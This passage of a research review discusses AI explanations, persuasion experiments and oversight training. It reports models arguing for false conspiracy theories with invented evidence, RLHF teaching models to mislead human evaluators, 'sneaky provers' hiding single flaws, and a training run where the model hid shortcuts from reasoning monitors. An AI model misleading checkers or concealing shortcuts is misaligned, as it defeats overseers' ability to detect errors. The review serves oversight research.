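*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists. This time, explanations improved accuracy, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). The new system showed only its highest-confidence reason, whereas the old one listed every reason it detected. The researchers suggest that the longer explanations may have confused people. If so, simplification helped, perhaps because it removed the reasons most likely to be wrong. But the new system was also more accurate, and participants no longer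 had to rate their trust and confidence for every image.

In both studies, everyone saw the explanations on a later pass through the same images, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again. The 2025 results also do not include a separate acceptance rate for wrong verdicts. The dermatologists may have accepted more right verdicts, rejected more wrong ones, or both.

Evidence on whether experience affects how much people benefit from explanations is mixed. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more from explanations. Those who rarely performed it did best when given a verdict without an explanation, and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. The 2025 study found no relationship between years of experience and benefit, but years in the profession are not the same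 as familiarity with dermoscopy.

The 2025 study also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. When the AI gave a verdict without an explanation, their gaze settled on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed with it and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Difficult images may cause both disagreement and longer inspection, so disagreement itself may not have made the dermatologists look harder. But the pattern matches the dropout-prediction study by Spillner and colleagues, where people spent less time on an answer that matched their own.

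### Separating the reader from the fit

None of these experiments isolates the effect of tailoring an explanation to its reader. Xu and colleagues varied the reader, but they also changed the task and the wording. Spitzer and colleagues varied the format for a single profession, but the AI's errors changed with the format. The two dermatology studies compared explanations in specialists' terms with no explanation at all, so they cannot show whether any effect came from receiving an explanation or from its familiar terms.

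A cleaner experiment would present the same wrong diagnosis, with the same reasons, in everyday language and in clinical vocabulary. Lay people and doctors would each see some cases in one version and some in the other, mixed with correct diagnoses worded in the same two ways. If familiar wording hides errors, lay people should miss more of them in the everyday version and doctors more in the clinical one. If familiar wording exposes errors by making them easier to understand, the pattern should reverse. If only expertise matters, doctors should catch more errors than lay people in both versions, and the wording should make little difference. Keeping the content equal would be hard, because clinical terms are often more precise than the everyday words that replace them.

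Xu and colleagues recommend adapting explanations to the user's expertise. For the public, they suggest showing the AI's uncertainty or replacing persuasive text with similar images. Their own results give little support for similar images. When the AI was wrong, these did slightly more harm than showing the AI's verdict alone.

For clinicians, they suggest a short rationale in routine cases and fuller evidence when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. This would save time and give clinicians more to examine when they disagree with the AI. But a clinician who had made the same mistake as the AI would receive only the short rationale.

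## Experiments with AI that is told to persuade

Persuasion researchers tell a model which side to argue for, whether or not that side is right. Their results show how persuasive a model can make a false claim through wording alone. Some researchers also compare a model that has personal information about the reader with the same model without it. This tests the effect of tailoring a message to its reader more directly than any of the medical studies do.

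### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed the theory with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion, and the study included only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

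In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the other, they required it to be accurate.

| Model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing for | Change in belief after arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
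| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it moved people about equally far in both directions. Among the three newer models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised it the least. Most of Grok's claims were false, but it still raised belief nearly as much as Claude did.

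In the first experiment, people who heard the case for the theory thought the model gave them more new information (6.15 vs. 5.14 out of 10) and stronger arguments (4.11 vs. 3.84 out of 5) than people who heard the case against it. They also rated it less adversarial and about equally unbiased. The second experiment gave similar ratings. (One sentence in the paper reports better ratings for the model that argued against the theories, but it contradicts the abstract and is probably a mistake.) These preferences are not very surprising, because the participants already half believed the theories and would not have seen the invented evidence before.

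The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. Arguments against the theories reduced the proportion of people willing to post in support of them by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theories raised it by at most nine points, whichever model was used, and none of the increases was significant. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake. If so, a checker who has to approve an answer publicly might be harder to mislead than these belief ratings suggest.

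### Accuracy instructions and corrections

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its misleading effect by more than half but barely changed its effect when it argued against the theories. Part of that reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. In those conversations, it often argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average. GPT-5.2 mostly did the same in the fourth experiment without any accuracy instruction, and it lowered belief by 14 points when it was supposed to raise it.

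When GPT-4o did argue for the theory under the accuracy instruction, it kept 64% of its usual effect. Costello and colleagues attribute this to *paltering*, misleading people with true statements, for instance by leaving out context or placing two facts side by side to suggest a false conclusion.

An instruction to be accurate also depends on the model recognising what is false. GPT-4o could use plenty of evidence against well-known conspiracy theories. But a model that deleted 60 pupils from the data without recognising why that mattered could try to follow the same instruction and still report nine points.

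Corrections worked well. After the conversation, people who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. But the correction came immediately, and people learned from it both that they had probably been misled and where. The result is good evidence that people will give up a false belief once someone identifies the errors, but it doesn't show that they would find the errors themselves.

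### Wrong answers to factual questions

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared wrong verdicts with and without explanations. The 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw a verdict from GPT-3, and could then change their rating. For false news headlines, "this is true" without an explanation raised belief by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32, about a third of the total effect.

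Explanations of false headlines were less persuasive when they were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. Readers evidently noticed some of these flaws. The finding in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers measured how far ratings moved. Someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower their rating much when an honest AI agrees.

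*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to succeed, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers knew the advice might not be helpful.

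The last two columns come from applying the signal detection formulas to the average accuracy rates. A person working alone counts as accepting the right option 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8%.

| Persuader | Accuracy when urged towards the right answer | Accuracy when urged towards the wrong answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
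| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.06 | −0.40 |

People were much more willing to accept an answer when Claude argued for it, but they were no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than people working alone. Readers could apparently see little that made the arguments for right answers better than those for wrong ones. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was somewhat lower with the persuader than without it (1.18 against 1.37).

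Claude's advantage over human persuaders may have come partly from words that express complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". Claude used these words more often than the humans did, and people complied more when a persuader used them. The analysis was exploratory and counted words without considering their context.

People became more discriminating with practice. Their compliance with Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. However, about half of Claude's arguments were for wrong answers, which gave people far more chances to catch errors than they would have with a system that is usually right.

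### Personal information or more apparent evidence

The best-known evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive has become weaker. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms, each against another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who didn't have it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

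That does not establish that the personal facts made the difference. Testing that requires a direct comparison between the two versions of GPT-4. The original paper reported this comparison as significant (p = 0.04), but the researchers had made a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) reports that the odds were 49% higher with personal information, with an interval from 3% lower to 128% higher (p = 0.07). The personal information may therefore have had a large benefit or none.

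*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of personalisation more precisely, in a much larger study. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers personalised the conversations in several ways, for example by giving the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Personalisation added 0.43 points of opinion change on a 100-point scale (95% interval, 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without it moved opinion by 8.5 points, according to the published version.

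Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. That 2.3-point gain was about five times the gain from personalisation. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. Some well-known psychological techniques, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than the basic instruction.

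The added claims were often less reliable. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the average conversation in the study lasted nine minutes, so few people could have checked them all. The amount of apparent evidence seems to have mattered more to persuasion than whether the evidence was true. Telling another model to fabricate information made its claims slightly less accurate and no more persuasive.

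Smaller studies of personalisation have had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the recipient raised more in donations than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Hackenburg and Margetts had earlier found that demographic information did not make political messages more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they caution that they tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and they expect other experiments to find an advantage.

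These comparisons also underestimate the effect of tailoring in the broad sense, because a model without a personal profile can still respond to what someone says during a conversation. In the conspiracy experiments, every conversation began with the participant's own description of the theory. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, perhaps partly because a conversation can answer a person's objections. The small benefit they measured came from adding personal information to conversations that already adapted to the person.

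### A second AI that advises the user

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation and a possible defence. Their 120 participants made four decisions after talking to an AI: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which business plan to present, and which files a coding assistant could access. In two of the four, the AI secretly tried to steer them towards a worse choice. In one of those two, it also had their personality scores and answers to questions about AI, programming and investing.

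Half the experiment's conditions included a *warden*, a second, weaker model that read the conversation and could send the user private warnings but could not block or change anything. One warning was that a website project did not require access to all of the user's personal files.

People made the choice the AI was steering them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was significant in every scenario except hiring. Some people might have made the worse choice without any persuasion, so the 65.4% figure overstates the AI's influence, but this does not affect the difference between the two figures.

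The warden also reduced good decisions by 8.6 points when the AI was honest, because it sometimes flagged ordinary discussion as manipulation. If it had only made people more suspicious, good decisions would probably have fallen further. The warden must also have helped people tell honest advice from manipulation, unless those with an honest AI and no warden made the right choice more than about 98% of the time.

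Personal information did not significantly help the AI in any scenario. The estimated effects ranged from a 19-point drop in success in hiring to a 20-point gain in the business pitch, so the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

Wachowiak and colleagues separately ran 16,212 simulated interactions in which language models also played the users. Across 14 scenarios, the warden cut the manipulative AI's success from 34.7% to 12.3% and the honest AI's success by 14.8 points. Even a warden no more capable than the simulated user brought manipulation down to 13.5%. Personal profiles again made no significant difference. The manipulation rate was 23 points lower with warnings that explained the problem than with fixed risk alerts. That result may not hold for people, because the simulated users followed the warden's advice far more closely than the human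 participants did.

### How much carries over to ordinary explanations

People cannot settle a political opinion by looking up the right answer, and few could work out whether a conspiracy theory is true during a short chat. Someone checking an explanation for errors can often verify it. The quiz questions had right answers, but the researchers banned web searches, so people had little to rely on beyond their own knowledge and the persuader's arguments. This makes the quiz more like a consultancy test, where an AI argues to a judge for an assigned answer, than like the situation of a manager who can open the script or ask a programmer.

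A model asked only to explain something clearly isn't being pushed to invent evidence or hide uncertainty, so these experiments probably exaggerate how much an ordinary explanation would mislead. Training can make a model more convincing without anyone telling it to mislead, but that is a separate question. An honest mistake could be harder to catch in one respect, because the warden looked for signs such as false urgency, guilt and growing pressure, and a sincere but mistaken paragraph about nine points would show none of them.

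The results also do not apply equally to every kind of tailoring. The most persuasive conversations were full of claims, while simplified explanations contain fewer. Claude's messages in the quiz were also harder to read than the human persuaders' messages, so easier wording cannot explain why they were more persuasive.

The persuasive models used personal information to win agreement, but an AI told that the manager could not read code might use that information to point out the deletion in plain words. The small gain in persuasion from personal information is therefore poor evidence about whether it would help her find the error.

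## Training experiments: rewarding a model for convincing text or for checkable text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more convincing even if nobody tells it to persuade. RLHF usually relies on a second model, the *reward model*, which learns to predict people's ratings and then scores the first model's outputs during training. People's approval can then rise without the work improving, as the theory of partial observation predicts.

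### Rewarding approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

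The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One predicted people's judgments of answers and arguments on this kind of question, and the other predicted chatbot users' general preferences between replies. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This was a reasonable stand-in for human approval, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

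| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the paper's headline results, these rates rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reading reward and by 18.3 points in programming. The models' share of right answers hardly changed.

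Evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to approve them. With the general reading reward, approval rose by 9.4 points, evaluators' errors rose by 7.4 and the model's correctness fell by 1.8. Together, these changes imply that for every 100 outputs, evaluators approved 9.3 more wrong ones and only 0.1 more right ones. If evaluators had just become more willing to approve answers, their approval of right ones would have risen too. The same calculation for programming, assuming that correctness did not change, gives about 14 more wrong programs approved and no more right ones.

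The evaluators put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. One, for example, started in favor of option A and ended in favor of option B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests.

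The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. In one case, the original model's program had its key step in a short function, where evaluators easily found the mistake. The trained model's program had no such function and passed every test the evaluators wrote, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original. Fitting text to a checker's habits can therefore make it less readable if the checker relies on something other than reading, such as running tests.

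### Bugs in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, neither reward model saw the passage, so they could favour answers only for sounding right. The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of passages that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged this too little to settle the question in about 88% of cases. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

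Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward. With the original code, the reward rose while correctness fell slightly, as in the original experiment. They next supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

They also tried the newer model and prompts with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose as correctness fell. The original pattern therefore depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

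The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF made the models more misleading about the passages. It applies to both reading results because the task-specific reward model had the same flaw. However, Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that version, and they do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

The human measurements still accurately describe how people responded to those particular models. Chandna and colleagues' corrected model made fewer mistakes, but a model could become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would find the remaining mistakes easier or harder to catch.

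The programming result is less affected. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment. The result also rests on only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

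Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passages to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and noted that shortened inputs are common in training software. But their own evaluators had the passages, so a reward model without them was much worse at judging answers than the people it stood in for. The reading experiment is better evidence of what happens when training rewards only plausibility than of what happens in ordinary RLHF.

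### Rewarding text that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI changed the reward to encourage a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. They hoped that people could check the solutions too. They used school mathematics problems whose answers they already knew.

The training proceeds in rounds:

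1. The small model, called the *verifier*, reads a balanced mixture of right and wrong solutions. It learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The large model, called the *prover*, writes solutions to a separate set of problems. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles. The *helpful prover* should write right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the *sneaky prover* should write wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
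3. The prover's new solutions join the examples for the next verifier. The researchers train that verifier from the same starting point as the last one, and then train a prover against it.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for several solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores no higher than the average earns −1 in either role. One that scores 2 points above the average, for example, earns the helpful prover 2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong. These two rewards are swapped for the sneaky prover.

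The sneaky prover supplies the wrong solutions that look most like right ones, so later verifiers have to get better at telling the two apart. This changes what the helpful prover must write to earn a high score. Without the sneaky prover, the verifier might see only clumsy mistakes and learn to accept any tidy-looking solution.

Kirchner and colleagues define the goal by two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that no prover of the same kind can make the verifier accept a wrong solution, so the verifier detects 100% of errors even when such a prover tries to hide them. They prove that, in an idealised game, a stable outcome exists exactly when both properties hold. This guarantee doesn't extend to real language models, so in their experiments they aim only to come close to both properties.

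The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with new sneaky provers, which needed more training to find a weakness in later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the initial round succeeded within the time allowed.

The results depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were also hard to read. The researchers suspect that the smallest verifier was too limited to check the work, and that the sneaky prover could easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. They did not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If the pattern is real, fitting text to a reader about as capable as the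 writer does not make the text clear.

### What people could check

Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them.

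Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and in less time. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the starting model, and the solutions were correct much more often. The training therefore avoided the loss of clarity that came with rewarding correctness alone. It did not make solutions clearer than the starting model's, which were probably quite readable already because that model had learned from human-written mathematics.

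Contractors judged the sneaky prover's solutions fairly accurately at first, but their accuracy fell over the rounds. The early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones tended to contain a single flaw in an otherwise sound argument, such as an equation that misrepresented the problem's wording. Deleting the pupils in the charity's script is a similar mistake, since every calculation after the deletion is correct.

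The drop in contractors' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions matters as much as the gain on the helpful prover's, partly because it is a more direct measure of how well they catch errors. Nearly all the sneaky solutions were wrong by the end of each round, so accuracy on them is close to the share of errors contractors caught. Accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions can improve even if contractors catch no more errors.

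The experiment also shows that solutions written to win a small model's approval tend to win human approval too, whether they are right or wrong. The honest and dishonest provers both learned from this model, the verifier. Readers therefore cannot conclude from an orderly solution that the writer's training made errors easy to spot.

The result for the sneaky prover does not show whether the helpful prover's own mistakes became harder to catch, because the sneaky prover earned rewards for hiding errors, while the helpful prover lost them for convincing wrong solutions. Researchers would need the contractors' error detection rate on the helpful prover's wrong solutions alone to settle this. The sneaky prover result also comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws.

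Another experiment rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier, whether the solution was right or wrong. Of the paper's experiments, this is the closest to ordinary RLHF. In each round, the prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier, and training stopped when the share of right solutions fell below 20%. Contractors' accuracy did not change significantly across rounds, though this result also comes from a flawed pilot. There was no sign that rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier made the text easier for people to check.

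### The accuracy cost and a separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues found that the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover rewarded only for correctness. They call this gap a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the share of problems solved at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other.

Accuracy may fall because the model has to use the same text to work out its answer and to persuade a small verifier. A language model reaches its answer partly by writing intermediate steps. If the reward also depends on how persuasive those steps are, the model has less freedom to explore, backtrack or use a method that the verifier cannot follow. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite its working in a readable form.

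Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a *solver* only for correctness, left it unchanged, and then trained a *translator* to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. As in the original game, the translator also had a sneaky role, in which it argued for a wrong answer.

The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A prover trained in the ordinary game got only 22.3% right. Translation almost completely avoided this loss of accuracy, but the comparison may be unfair to the ordinary game, because its prover had no separate space for working before it wrote its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have caused much of the difference.

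The study did not test the translations on people. The translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. That could make the proofs easier to read, but it could also mean the translator was leaving things out.

### Does the translation keep the error?

A checker needs a translation that preserves the solver's accuracy and, when the solver is wrong, keeps the mistake visible. Kim and Lee call a translation *faithful* if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution, and 99.8% of the translations met that standard on test problems. But the standard does not cover the steps leading to that answer. A summary of the charity's script that reported nine points but omitted the deleted pupils would still count as faithful.

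In mathematics, a full argument for a wrong answer must contain a flaw, but when a translator rewrites a solver's argument, the flaw may be a different one or harder to see. Suppose a baker has 24 rolls, sells 6 in the morning and then sells half of the remainder, which leaves 9. A solver might write "half of the 24 rolls is 12" and conclude that 6 are left. A translator could shorten this to "24 − 6 − 12 = 6". The arithmetic is correct and the final answer is the same, but the words that exposed the misreading are gone, so the reader has to work out where the 12 came from.

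In the theoretical version of the game, a translator that keeps the solver's answer gets a higher reward when the verifier finds its text more convincing, whether or not the answer is right. Kim and Lee note in their proof that both translator roles therefore amount to tricking the verifier when the solver is wrong.

The reward in their experiment tries to correct for this, but its numbers partly undo the correction. For each solution, the translator writes four versions, and the researchers rescale the verifier's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version with a below-average score earns −2. One with an above-average score earns that score if the solver was right and loses it if the solver was wrong. Take four versions that all keep the solver's answer:

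| Verifier's rescaled score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| −0.4 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.1 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, a version slightly more convincing than average gets the highest reward, and the two least convincing versions get the lowest. Different scores would not reverse this pattern, because with only four versions no rescaled score can reach 2, so an above-average version always loses less than a below-average one. The translator therefore has some incentive to make wrong answers more convincing than it typically does, but not as convincing as possible.

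In theory, the verifier is guaranteed to be perfectly sound at equilibrium, so it would reject a wrong answer however the translator presented it. A real verifier is imperfect, and its ability to reject wrong answers doesn't show that a person reading the translation could do the same. Researchers could test the translator more directly by planting known errors in the solver's work and comparing how often people catch them in the original and in the translation. The translator has solved the problem of accuracy, but its effect on people's ability to catch errors remains untested.

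### A penalty on written reasoning

Separating the working from the explanation also lets the working stay free of pressure to please a reader. Kirchner and colleagues warned that optimising a model's written reasoning might lead the model to hide its intentions. Google later saw a related effect by accident.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalised the model for shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts not mentioned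 in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose a monitor catches every shortcut mentioned in the model's reasoning, but no others. Its error detection rate would have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%. Yet the training would have seemed to work well to anyone who judged it by how often the model discussed shortcuts.

The 61% figure measures vocabulary, not shortcuts. If shortcuts became 26% more common, as their signs did, the number that the reasoning openly mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it left out roughly quadrupled. The model apparently learned to use fewer incriminating words much faster than it learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.

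This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over to larger runs. In a similar Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty itself probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

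A reasoning trace is useful to a checker partly because nobody has shaped it for a reader. Once the reward depends on how the trace looks, the trace becomes text tailored to its audience, even if it still looks like raw output.

### Fitting text to approval or to accuracy

A model trained for approval is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its answer. A model trained for the checker's accuracy is rewarded when the checker accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The two rewards can encourage opposite ways of writing. In the invented figures below, half the answers are wrong. The first two rows use the acceptance rates for bare and explained answers from the earlier worked example, and the third adds a style that makes errors easier to see.

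| Style | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | Checker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 70% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| Persuasive explanation | 85% | 60% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Checkable explanation | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Training on approval would rank the persuasive explanation best of the three and the checkable one worst, while training on accuracy would reverse that order. Both kinds of training produce text tailored to the checker, so knowing that a text is tailored is not enough to tell which kind produced it.

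Researchers have also rewarded models only for being correct. This gives a model no incentive to make its errors either convincing or visible. When Wen and colleagues tried it, their models improved and misled evaluators far less often when wrong. Kirchner and colleagues found that prolonged training of this kind made solutions unintelligible. The findings are compatible, because text can be hard to check without being persuasive.

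Rewarding the checker's accuracy requires somebody to know which answers are right. Kirchner and colleagues had the answer to every training problem, but no such answer exists for most of the work that people need help supervising. The charity manager, for example, asked her question because she didn't know the answer. In such cases, the method would depend on habits learned from problems with known answers carrying over to problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues hope this will happen but did not test it.

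A verifier can also reach high accuracy in training by relying on the wrong cue. When Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness ahead of persuading the verifier, the game worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had drifted into recognisably different styles, so the verifier could tell right solutions from wrong ones without following the mathematics. A person who learned to judge by style could also do well while every wrong solution came in the sneaky style, but would miss a helpful model's mistakes, because those come in its usual style.

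## Oversight experiments: a person judging a stronger model's own case

When there is no answer key, a person may have to judge a stronger model's work directly. The model does the task and explains what it did, and the person, who could not have done the task, accepts or rejects the result. The charity manager is in this position when a model writes the script, runs it and tells her what it found.

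Overseeing a stronger model differs from using an AI as an ordinary decision aid. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, one model made the diagnosis and another wrote the explanation. In oversight, the same model does both, so whatever caused a mistake can also shape the explanation. For example, if a model wrongly treats deleting 60 pupils from the data as harmless, its explanation may not mention the deletion. The judge also knows less than the model, whereas people in the maze experiments could solve most of the mazes alone. Errors may be rarer than in experiments, where researchers usually make a quarter or half of the AI's answers wrong. The judge's verdict may also become a training reward, in which case the model learns to repeat any mistake that the judge reliably misses.

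### One wrong answer under three methods

Suppose the manager asks whether the reading programme raised scores among the pupils who enrolled. The model answers yes, but the correct answer is that the data don't show this.

In *consultancy*, the manager can question the AI that defends the answer. This consultant reports that 140 pupils sat both tests and gained nine points on average. If the manager asks whether anyone was left out, the consultant can truthfully reply that the script includes every pupil with two scores, without mentioning whether any pupils missed a test.

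In *debate*, an opposing AI points out that 200 pupils enrolled and 60 left before the final test, perhaps because they were struggling. The first AI might reply that the pupils who left have no final scores to average. The manager still has to decide who is right, but she now knows the dispute is about the pupils who left. Debate relies on false claims being harder to defend than to expose.

In *critique*, a second model lists problems with the answer without defending an alternative. It might list the 60 pupils, the missing margin of error and a change of test halfway through the year. If the test never changed, the last item is a false alarm, and the manager may not be able to tell it from the real problem.

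### Judging a model that is usually right

Many experiments assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the AI instead chooses which answer to defend, as a deployed model would. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested people in roughly this situation in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Their two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The AI was right on 75% of them, and participants knew it was usually, but not always, right.

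In the first study, 192 online workers each answered four questions, one per subject. They guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again, spending about seven minutes per question. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine the model, such as asking about each option separately. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Half also knew they could earn a £6 bonus for effective questioning, but this made no significant difference.

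Talking to GPT-3.5 raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Each participant faced exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. In 72 of those 192 cases (37.5%), the participant finished with the right answer, but in 20 of the 72, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues credit 40 of the 72, about one in five of all 192 cases, to participants who drew out contradictions or pieced together what they had learned.

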